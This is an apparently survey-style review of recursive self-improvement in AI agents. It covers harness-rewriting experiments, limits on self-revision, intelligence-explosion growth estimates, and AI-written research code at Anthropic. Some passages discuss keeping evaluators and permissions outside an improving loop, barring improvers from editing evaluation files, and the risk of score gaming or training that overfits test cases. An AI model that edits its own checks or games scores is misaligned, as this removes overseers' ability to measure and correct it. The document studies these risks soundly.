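An improver's updating score is the average gain it produces across three task models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. A task model's benefit is its largest gain from any of those same three models acting as improver. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (where agents combine tools from real online services) and SkillsBench (86 tasks in 11 fields). Improvers could edit skills, written procedures the agent can load. On MCP-Atlas they could also edit prompts and memory, but they could never change the tools.

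| Average gain from each improver's updates (points) | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

The best and worst improvers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, came close to Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and beat it on SkillsBench. In one SkillsBench task, the two models wrote skills with the same five steps for counting jobs in a stream of events. Either skill raised an Opus agent's score from 0.67 to 1.

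Lin and colleagues call updating ability "flat", which fits the SWE-bench results better than the MCP-Atlas results. The gains on MCP-Atlas were small, but Opus's updates produced six times the gain of Qwen3-235B's. The scoring method probably also narrowed the differences, because it counted the agent's first attempt at each task, and the early tasks ran in a harness that the improver had barely changed.

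The task model made a larger difference:

| Task model's score (%), starting harness → best updated harness | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 → 8.0 | 3.6 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 → 40.0 | 25.0 → 29.3 | 4.7 → 5.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 → 42.0 | 28.0 → 35.0 | 0.0 → 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 → 68.4 | 42.4 → 46.0 | 5.8 → 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 → 76.0 | 54.0 → 57.2 | 24.4 → 27.9 |
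| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 → 76.8 | 61.0 → 64.6 | 25.6 → 31.4 |

On SWE-bench Verified and MCP-Atlas, mid-capability models gained the most. The strongest models already solved many of the tasks, so they had less room to improve. Results on SkillsBench are noisier, and the weakest and strongest models gained the same amount there.

Qwen3-32B had plenty of room to improve but often failed to use the skills it was given. On SkillsBench, it loaded a skill in only 25% of runs, compared with 96% for Opus. In one run it picked the right skill but put the loading request inside a larger command, which the harness rejected. When it loaded a skill, it followed the guidance 14% of the time, against 76% for Opus. One skill for turning an essay into an audiobook listed other speech programs to try if the first failed, but Qwen3-32B never tried them after the first step failed.

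A harness can help weak models more if it doesn't rely on them to choose and follow instructions. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found large and robust gains when strong models built harnesses for weak ones. Such a harness can sort the tasks, break them into steps and solve some parts with ordinary code.

On SWE-bench Verified, updates written by a 9-billion-parameter model achieved about 90% of the gain from Opus's updates. This doesn't fit a sharp capability threshold for improvers, where updates from models below it would be nearly useless and updates from models above it would be much better. If there is a threshold for writing useful skills, it lies below the smallest model tested, at least for that kind of work. The value of the updates also rose and then fell as task models got stronger. The peak depends on task difficulty, so a harder benchmark would give the strongest models room to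 gain again.

### Letting the model run the search

In those experiments, a fixed loop determined what evidence the improvers saw, when they made updates and which files they could edit. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (Xue and Yang, 2026) tested what happens when the improver makes more of these decisions itself.

Researchers had models revise a written skill for tasks such as answering questions and editing spreadsheets. They compared two fixed methods with a process the model designs itself. SkillOpt, the first fixed method, follows set stages and keeps only changes that raise the validation score. GEPA, the second, runs an evolutionary search over versions of the text. In the self-designed process, the model revising the skill decides which tasks to run, what to rewrite, when to return to an earlier version and when to stop. With GPT-5.5 revising the skill, this process won 12 of 14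 comparisons with the fixed methods, tied one and lost one by 0.21 points. GPT-5.5 needed the evidence from running the tasks. When it rewrote the skill once without that evidence, it did worse in all four settings tested, and on mathematics the rewritten skill was worse than the original.

Weaker improvers reversed the result. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks in each of these runs:

| Final score (%) by improver | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.5 |
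|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, self-designed process | No valid action | 49.2 | 65.3 |
| Mathematics, SkillOpt | 55.6 | 58.9 | 61.3 |
| Question answering, self-designed process | No valid action | 68.1 | 75.1 |
| Question answering, SkillOpt | 65.8 | 71.6 | 72.2 |

With the medium model, the self-designed process scored 9.68 points lower than SkillOpt on mathematics and 3.50 lower on question answering. Switching to GPT-5.5 raised SkillOpt's scores by 2.42 and 0.64 points, but raised the self-designed process's scores by 16.13 and 7.07. SkillOpt's small gains resemble the flat results that Lin and colleagues found with their fixed loop. An improver's ability seems to matter much more when the improver has to organise the search as well as write the updates.

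Xu's experiments, which had no gate to reject a bad edit, point the same way. The stronger model in each family gained more.

Even here, the evidence for a sharp threshold is limited. Each score in the table comes from a single run, and GPT-5.5's lead on mathematics is only five questions out of 124. The medium model was limited to the number of tokens GPT-5.5 had used, while SkillOpt kept its full budget. The medium model's process still improved the original skill on both tasks, raising the mathematics score from 30.6% to 49.2%. The smallest model failed because it wrote its commands in an invalid format, which a more tolerant interface might have corrected. A team using the same models could therefore move the apparent threshold by changing the interface or the budget.

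In Xue and Yang's experiments, the self-designed process used a median of 34.3% of the tokens budgeted for running the task model under SkillOpt, but GPT-5.5 used slightly more tokens than SkillOpt's budget for the improver in three of eight settings. The process could therefore save money when the task model is expensive to run, but much less when the improver accounts for most of the cost.

Reading the finished skills was a poor way to predict how they would behave. Across the eight settings, how much the two methods' skills differed in wording correlated only weakly, at about 0.31, with how much they differed in which tasks they solved. On one spreadsheet benchmark, both skills scored 76.1% and had the same result on 90% of the tasks, despite very different editing histories. Eight pairs are too few for a firm estimate, but engineers who review a model's changes by reading them should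 probably test them too.

An agent that is free to run the search also needs good instructions. In Kong, Hui and colleagues' *FreeEvolve* (2026), a coding agent controls the whole search, guided by a short file of instructions. With instructions written by people, it improved new task agents by at most 1.1 points. The researchers then had another agent revise the instructions, judging each version by the task agents it produced. With the revised instructions, the gains were 2.2 to 13.8 points. The full system matched or beat hand-designed search methods on six of seven measures, but GEPA had a higher average on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (84.7% against 82.5%). Each method ran its search only once, so some of the differences may be due to luck.

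### What people still decide

Xue and Yang kept the objective, the permitted operations and data, the budget and the evaluator fixed, and together they call these the "optimization contract". The improver could try different ways to get a better score, but it couldn't change how results were scored or run the final test early. Kong and colleagues set similar limits. Lin and colleagues also barred improvers from editing the evaluation files.

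Weng argues that the evaluator and the permission controls should stay outside the loop that changes the harness, with people reviewing important decisions. She compares a program that edits its own harness to one that can edit its operating system, where the usual boundaries between the program and its controls no longer hold. She thinks people should "move up the stack", spending less time on individual prompts and more on deciding what the system is for and what it may access.

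People fixed the goals, evaluators and permissions in these experiments, so the results can't show whether models would choose them well. Some of those choices also depend on preferences that aren't in any run record. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, for example, someone has to decide whether solving one more task is worth using almost ten times as many tokens.

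## Can the improvement run without limit?

Most of the improvement runs so far ended because they reached a limit on rounds, time or money. If a team removed those limits and left a system revising its own harness, "unlimited improvement" could mean three different things:

- Endless running. The loop never stops making changes.
- A growing reachable set. The reachable set is everything that a given model and harness can do, including the changes they can make to the harness. It grows when the system gains an ability it didn't have before.
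- Acceleration. Each gain in capability takes less time than the last.

A system can have any one of these without the others. A loop that keeps switching a turn limit between 12 and 18 could run forever, but it will never do better than the better of those two settings. A harness that gains support for one more file format every month has a growing reachable set, but it improves at a steady pace and stops when the money runs out. An improver might find fixes worth two, four and eight points in successive weeks and then have nothing left to fix. Its improvement accelerated for three weeks before stopping, but its reachable set never grew, because all the fixes were possible from the start.

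### Why gains shrink under a ceiling

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights), Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) asked when a coding agent that keeps revising its own work must run out of room to improve. For their central result, they assume a fixed ceiling on quality, and the proof takes only a few lines.

Call the starting quality V₀, the ceiling B, and the gains in successive rounds g₁, g₂ and so on. Quality after n rounds can't be above the ceiling, so

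V₀ + g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ ≤ B.

The total gain can therefore never exceed B − V₀, however long the loop runs. For any positive c, however small, at most (B − V₀)/c rounds can gain c or more, because any more would push quality past the ceiling. After the last of those rounds, every gain is smaller than c. Since this holds for every c, the gains must shrink to zero.

Suppose an agent's quality starts at 0.40 and cannot exceed 0.80. If each round of improvement closes half the remaining gap, its quality rises to 0.60, then 0.70, then 0.75. After ten rounds it is about 0.7996. The loop can continue forever, but all the later rounds together would add only about 0.0004.

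Suppose that after the third round the agent writes a tool for running the project's tests, and that the same frozen model could reach 0.90 with this tool. The room left for improvement rises from 0.05 to 0.15. If each round still closes half the gap, the next gain is 0.075 instead of 0.025. The gains had been shrinking steadily, and someone watching only the weights, which never changed, would have had no warning of the increase. More rewrites might raise the ceiling again, but if the highest possible score is 1, the gains must still shrink eventually.

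Real loops don't improve in every round, and in Evo-Bench the later rounds often damaged a good harness. The argument still applies to the best version so far, if the system saves it.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that self-revision levels off if the reachable set is fixed, and can avoid this only if the set keeps growing. But their proof depends mostly on the score having a maximum. They acknowledge that self-revision may level off even if the set keeps growing, because each new ability may add less than the one before. And a fixed set of edits could keep raising a score that has no maximum. For example, each time a system applies an edit that adds a server, its website might be able to handle more requests. The researchers expect progress on such measures to slow down as well, because of overfitting, harder remaining errors and score gaming, but they don't prove this.

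### A levelling score can hide growing capability

An agent's ability to finish long projects can improve greatly even as its gains on a benchmark shrink. Suppose its success rate on a benchmark of hour-long tasks rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. The first gain is nine points and the second is less than one. If a project consists of 100 such tasks, all of which must succeed, and failures are independent, the agent's chance of finishing it rises from about 0.003% (0.9¹⁰⁰) to 37% and then to 90%.

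A ceiling on improvement also doesn't guarantee safety. An agent would still be dangerous if it leveled off when it could break into 95% of the computer systems it was tested on. The stationarity result shows that gains on a bounded score must fade, but not how quickly they fade or what the system can do by then.

### Does a frozen model have its own ceiling?

To apply the result to harnesses, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make two assumptions:

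1. Rewriting the harness can enlarge the reachable set while the weights stay the same.
2. For any given model, there is a best level of quality that no harness it can build will exceed.

If both hold and the model is frozen, the loop will eventually level off, though its behaviour may be unsteady until then. Someone would have to change the model's weights or design to go beyond the ceiling. Lean, a proof-checking program, verified the algebra, but it can't check whether the assumptions are true of real agents, and nobody has measured either one.

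There is good reason to believe the first assumption. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent that can't check its fixes because one test fails at random. It writes a script that isolates the test, and from then on it can check them. The web tools in Evo-Bench, which greatly improved a frozen model's search score, also support the assumption, as does Gai and colleagues' proof about network problems.

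But a higher score doesn't by itself show that the reachable set has grown. The Evo-Bench seed already had a command line, so the task model might occasionally have written its own web tools. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that choosing the best of five attempts with the original harness beat a single attempt with the evolved one. Some harness edits may only make an already possible success more likely.

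To tell the difference, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose measuring coverage, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in many attempts. They would keep the model fixed and test it with four harnesses. The first has no tools, the second can run tests, the third can also search code, and the fourth can write its own tools and keep them. If coverage levels off at a higher point with the richer harnesses, they have brought new tasks within the agent's reach. If it levels off at the same point, they only help the agent succeed sooner. The researchers haven't run this experiment, and they admit that the boundary between the two cases is blurred. For example, writing a test is ordinary reasoning, but running it is much like acquiring a new tool.

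The second assumption is harder to judge. No model can score above 100% on a benchmark, so the assumption is only interesting if the ceiling is lower than that and depends on the model. In Xue and Yang's experiments, letting the improver design its own search worked better than fixed methods with GPT-5.5 but worse with a medium model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say their theory predicts this pattern. The results fit the theory but don't show that the medium model had reached a ceiling, since a different harness might have helped it more.

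A harness can also supply abilities that the model lacks. If a model can install a chess engine, it can win games that it would lose by itself, and if its harness can reach the internet, it may be able to pay a stronger model to do the work. The limit on improvement therefore depends on the software, data and computing power that the harness can reach, as well as on the model's weights. A harness that can retrain the model can change the weights too. In a system called SEAL, a model writes its own training data and then learns from it, but its performance on earlier tasks declined as the updates accumulated.

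Using several agents doesn't remove the ceiling on any single task, because the best of their answers can't be better than the best answer that one of them can reach. Across a whole benchmark, several agents can do better than any one of them. If one agent can solve only the first of two tasks and another can solve only the second, choosing the better answer each time solves both. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that more agents don't raise the ceiling, which therefore doesn't follow for a whole benchmark. In their experiment, though, the agents tended to fail on the same tasks. Every round had at least one task that none of the 30 runs in the pool solved, and most of the runs failed on 23 of the 55 tasks. All the runs used models from one company, so a more varied group might do better.

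### What the revision data show

The 55 tasks came from SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each made one attempt to fix each bug, then had up to three rounds of revision. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues scored each fix by the share of tests it passed and tracked the best score so far. Sonnet's best score rose by an average of 0.156 in the first round, 0.068 in the second and 0.029 in the third. Haiku's rose by 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033.

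The gains would have shrunk, as they do in the theory, even without a ceiling on what the agent could reach. There are two simpler reasons. The loop stopped calling the model once a task passed and counted later rounds as gains of zero, and the tasks still unsolved were harder than average. The experiment also couldn't show what happens when an agent rewrites its harness, because the harness stayed the same throughout.

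A second data set covered 401 sessions in which programmers at a software company used AI in their everyday work. These sessions included 1,211 commits, or saved sets of code changes. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of lines changed fell as the session went on. But 9,395 sessions from before the company's programmers had AI tools followed the same pattern. The amount of change fell by about 14% per commit in those sessions, compared with about 23% in the AI sessions.

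People probably make the big changes first and polish them afterwards, with or without AI, so the data can't show that a fixed reachable set caused the decline. The number of lines changed is also a poor measure of improvement, because a one-line repair may matter more than a thousand lines of new code. The share of changes kept was no larger in sessions with Claude Opus than in sessions with the less capable Sonnet, which suggests that this kind of measure misses differences in ability.

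### When would progress speed up?

The stationarity result is stated in rounds and doesn't cover how long each round takes. Whether progress accelerates also depends on that time, and on whether a better system does research faster.

Yudkowsky's case for acceleration rests on the second point. If each improvement also makes the improver more intelligent, growth has an additional source that human culture never had. This is a good reason to take acceleration seriously, but it doesn't settle whether the extra intelligence would outweigh the rising difficulty of finding improvements.

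Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares the two effects with a simple model. In the model, AI does all AI research on a fixed amount of hardware. One AI researcher starts by writing one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers.

Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write the six papers, and four researchers need 4.5 months to write the 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the next doubling takes only three papers instead of six, two researchers finish it in 1.5 months. If every doubling takes 50% more papers than the last in this way, each one takes three-quarters as long as the one before.

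Forethought sums up this balance in a number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the cumulative research effort doubles. To double software once, cumulative effort must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each new doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous one. But there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

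Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

| r | Each doubling takes | First four doublings, if the first takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 30, 40, 54 and 73 days |
| 1 | As long as the last | 30, 30, 30 and 30 days |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long as the last | 30, 24, 19 and 15 days |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long as the last | 30, 19, 12 and 7.5 days |

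At r = 0.7, improvement never stops but keeps getting slower. The early gains could still be large, because five doublings in the first ten months would make the software 32 times better.

At r = 1.5, the formula makes the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 145 days, which is impossible. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. The claim is that such a curve could fit well over a wide range of capabilities before some limit takes over.

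Ord also shows that capability can grow at an accelerating rate forever without becoming infinite. If capability, A, grows at a rate of A × log(A), its percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A remains finite at every point in time. A small change in the formula can therefore determine whether capability becomes infinite by some date or only keeps accelerating, and the two cases are hard to tell apart using historical data.

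### Current estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the efficiency of AI software rises about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of research staff at leading AI companies rises about 2.4-fold. Taking the ratio of the two growth rates gives

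r = ln(2.51) ÷ ln(2.36) = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

At that value, each doubling would take about 96% as long as the last. Tadepalli's 95% range runs from 0.45, where each doubling would take more than twice as long as the last, to 2.52, where each would take two-thirds as long.

Other estimates are just as uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives estimates for three fields of AI, including reinforcement learning, where the range was 0.38 to 2.71. Tadepalli also lists an earlier estimate for computer chess by Erdil and colleagues.

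| What the estimate measures | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Forethought estimated r at about 1 to 4 after including improvements not counted in the efficiency figures, such as better harnesses and new capabilities. It then lowered the estimate to about 0.5 to 2, because past progress may have depended on growing supplies of hardware. Both adjustments were rough guesses. Forethought still thought an explosion was reasonably likely if AI took over all AI research.

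The data behind all these figures are poor. Ho and Whitfill stress that their measures of research effort and progress are very imperfect. For example, they counted the people publishing papers in a field, which leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped. Most of the estimates also measure the cost of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of using the model. Tadepalli gives the most weight to the cost of use, but that estimate comes from a small set of models over a short period.

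In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate that full automation could make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, if r stayed the same and nothing else got in the way. But their calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Models of research usually assume that it less than doubles the rate, since people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the rate of progress and r was unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take almost two years.

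AI doesn't yet do all AI research, so a different threshold applies today. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express it in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. They assume algorithms and research effort are growing at about the same rate, and find that each unit of algorithmic improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, adds about 6.5 points. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research output by about 1/6.5, or 15%. Their rough calculation from the past two years suggests the real effect is smaller. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

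### Can more AI researchers replace better ones?

The simple formula treats doubling the number of AI researchers as equivalent to making them twice as good. That can't be right in general, because a large number of first-year students might never make a discovery that one exceptional researcher could. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power can do on tasks AI can already handle, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can handle at all.

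An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and then waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, although the range of 0.60 to 8.22 extends below it. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust finding. How fast efficiency is improving was also by far the largest source of uncertainty.

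For the capability estimate, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none longer, and uses the growth in that length to estimate how much human work remains. Under this assumption, each doubling of the length automates about 60% of the remaining work.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI can take over any task people understand well enough to define, but that people will still be needed for the last part of the work, which falls between tasks and is hard to specify. At many software companies, AI now writes nearly all the code. Narayanan observes that these companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. If AI research works the same way, the length of the tasks AI can complete will overstate how close it is to automating the whole process.

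The software industry is an imperfect comparison, because an AI company can quickly test whether a new training method works, while a software company may take months to learn whether its customers like a new feature. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to compress a great deal of progress into one year, partly because AI has done so well in fields where it can check its answers. The disagreement is largely about how much of AI research can be checked this way.

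### Experiments need computing power

More AI researchers will have more ideas, but they still need computing power to test them. If hardware is fixed, they may have to wait for experiments to finish.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. It can in their basic model, but not in a second model, where the experiments that matter are close in scale to the largest training runs. Their limited data are consistent with an intelligence explosion only under the basic model.

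Forethought replies that better algorithms let experiments run on less computing power. If researchers could train a system the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, they could run far more experiments of that size. This helps if small experiments remain informative. But if researchers must test each idea at close to the scale of the latest model, each test will still take up much of the hardware, because they will use the better algorithms to train more capable models.

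There is evidence on both sides. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power, so small tests can reveal a lot. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured improvement in software may come from a few changes that work best at large scale. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which has a much larger advantage in big training runs than in small ones. Researchers with a fixed amount of hardware might miss the next change of this kind, or be unable to benefit from it. On the other hand, Epoch AI thinks some analyses underestimated how fast software has been improving, which would make an explosion more likely.

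Tadepalli's simulations don't settle this, because they include only the computing power used to run AI researchers, not the power needed for experiments and training new models. The 49% figure therefore doesn't account for this bottleneck.

### Training takes time

A new model can't help to design its successor until it has finished training, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. If it stays at three months, there can be only four generations a year, however much each one improves on the last. Capability could still rise very quickly, but it could reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrank towards zero.

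Forethought expects companies to shorten their training runs if progress speeds up. A company that made training 30 times more efficient could finish a run in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. That would delay an explosion but not prevent one. However, each generation would be less capable than it would have been with a longer run, and training may have a minimum duration that greater efficiency can't reduce.

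Rewriting a harness avoids most of this delay. AIDE² tried 99 rewrites in eight days, about one every two hours, without training a new model. Testing a harness usually takes far less computing power than a large training run. But a loop that changes only the harness is also the most likely to reach the limit of what a frozen model can do. As the loop approaches that limit, more research produces less and less improvement, and r falls towards zero. Faster harness rewrites could therefore contribute to lasting acceleration only if they also helped people or AI systems build better models.

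## Do self-written harnesses lead to stronger models?

A better harness could help to produce a better model by three routes:

- Training data. An agent does better work in the new harness, and developers train the next model on records of that work.
- Joint improvement. One system both rewrites the harness and trains the model, switching between the two.
- Faster research. Agents with better harnesses write code and run experiments for the people who build the next model.

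Researchers have tested parts of the first two in small experiments. The third operates across whole companies. These companies already report large effects, but it is much harder to tell how much the harness contributed.

### Turning better work into training data

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, looked for a cheap way to improve the records an agent leaves behind. (This Lee is not the one who led the work on Meta-Harness.) Their harness is a written plan in the prompt. It lists the helper agents, their instructions, what information they pass to one another and the order in which they work. Each round has three steps:

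1. The agent does the task with the current plan.
2. A second language model, acting as judge, compares the result with the one from the previous plan and picks the better, or calls a tie.
3. A third model call rewrites the plan, using the history of the judge's verdicts. It never sees the judge's criteria.

This is much cheaper than a search over many harnesses. Comparing 20 harnesses with one another would take 20 runs and 190 comparisons, while each round here takes one run and one comparison. To justify comparing a plan only with its predecessor, the researchers assume that each plan has some underlying quality, u, and that

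P(new beats old) = σ(u_new − u_old),

where σ is a rising function that equals ½ at zero. A plan that would win more than half its comparisons must then be better than the old one. One comparison is only a noisy sign of this, so the rewriter sees the whole history. The model also assumes that quality is a single number. The judge weighed six criteria, including rigour, presentation and reproducibility, and it could in principle prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

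The experiment used 30 machine-learning research tasks that a language model had written from job advertisements in finance, robotics and pharmacy. After two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its "high" reasoning setting beat the same model on its maximum setting in 20 of the 30 tasks. Opus 4.7 overtook its own higher settings after one round. Opus 4.8 took two rounds to overtake its own, which included "ultracode", a setting in which Anthropic's software creates helper agents as needed. The evolved plans cost up to 60% less than ultracode. Sonnet and Opus 4.8 wrote about the same amount in each round, so longer output doesn't explain their improvement. Lee, Xu and colleagues think the agents got better at passing on only the information that mattered.

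The results may not carry over to other work, because the judge used the same criteria in the search and the final comparison, and each plan was tested on the task it had evolved on. More importantly, nobody trained a model on the records. Lee, Xu and colleagues describe their work as the first half of the loop. The second half could still fail. For example, if the judge gave a high score to a polished report with a subtle statistical mistake, the next model would learn the mistake. A direct test would train two copies of a model on equal amounts of work, one with records from the original plan and the other with records from the evolved plan.

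*Harness-S* (2026) covers the training half. It keeps a pool of related harnesses, uses them to rescue tasks the basic agent fails, and trains a single model on the successful behaviour. The updated model then affects where the system directs its next rescue attempts. But the pool stays fixed during training, so the system learns from harnesses without writing better ones. Gai and colleagues' experiments also suggest that training does not transfer all of the benefit to the weights, since their small model without the harness never fully matched its performance with it.

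### Changing the harness and the weights together

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of change in one loop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a first harness for the open model GPT-OSS-120B, which does the tasks. After each batch, Sonnet reads the full records and chooses between rewriting the harness and training the model. It also picks the training method. The training uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of extra ones.

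The clearest results come from LawBench, where the agent reads a description of a Chinese criminal case and picks the right charge from 191. With its first harness, the agent got 13.5% right. Sonnet's edits led the agent to build a conventional text classifier and tune its settings, which raised accuracy to 50.0% before progress stalled. Sonnet then switched to training, and accuracy rose to 70.1%, compared with the previous best of 45.0%.

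Harness edits therefore produced almost two-thirds of the gain, though whichever method goes first gets the easy improvements. The 70.1% may also be inflated. During training, the system ran each script the model wrote on the test cases and rewarded the model according to the answers, so it may have learned to suit those particular cases. The comparison also had no version that trained the model in its first harness, which would have shown whether the harness edits were needed.

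The combined method also beat harness edits alone on the other two tasks. One was to speed up a graphics-chip program used in predicting protein structures. The final version ran in 1,017 microseconds, compared with 1,161 for the previous best. The other was to remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, where the score rose from a previous best of 0.240 to 0.289.

The improver did not get better, because Sonnet's weights stayed the same throughout and the model it trained did not take over the job of improving. This is repeated improvement, in the sense used earlier, and it produced a specialist in each task rather than a stronger general model. *HELIX* (2026) proposes a cycle in which changes to both the model and the harness carry over into the next round. The paper also describes a later version of HarnessX that combines harness edits with reinforcement learning across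 several harnesses.

### Agents that do AI research

Anthropic already uses the third route. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

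Anthropic also tested parts of the research process separately:

- Running experiments towards a fixed goal. The task was to make the code that trains a small model run faster. Claude Opus 4 managed a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview managed about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.
- Designing experiments. Agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Performance could fall anywhere between a known floor and a known ceiling, and two researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.
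- Choosing what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done. Another Claude, which knew how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time.

The last result matters most for recursive self-improvement, because a system that builds its own successor has to choose the direction of the research. It suggests that Claude can catch some of a researcher's mistakes but isn't ready to replace the researcher's judgement.

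According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), a December 2025 OpenAI post described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

### More code is not the same as more progress

Anthropic says that eight times the code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. One reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up part of a process. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

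overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and AI makes that part eight times faster. The week's work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of a week, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as productive. Even instant coding would only double their output. Anthropic has already run into this limit because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

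Kwa (2026), of the AI testing nonprofit METR, calculated that eight times the code implies more than twice the output per researcher. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Surveys give a similarly wide range. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which the company thinks is somewhat high. A survey of technical workers by METR (2026) found a median threefold increase in speed, but the value of their work rose only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people also use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 useful fixes at Anthropic that nobody would have spent the time to make by hand. The supervising engineer thought they would have taken a person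 four years.

A randomised experiment would be more reliable than asking people, but has become hard to run. METR (2026) tried to compare developers working with and without AI, and found that many no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without it. The developers who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to stay away, so the experiment probably underestimated the effect.

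| What someone measured | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | 8 times |
| Output, as Anthropic research staff judged it | 4 times |
| Value of work, as technical workers judged it | 1.4–2 times |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | About 2 times |

### How fast are Anthropic's models improving?

The last row comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most direct attempt so far to measure progress itself. Over 11 weeks, a small METR team studied internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

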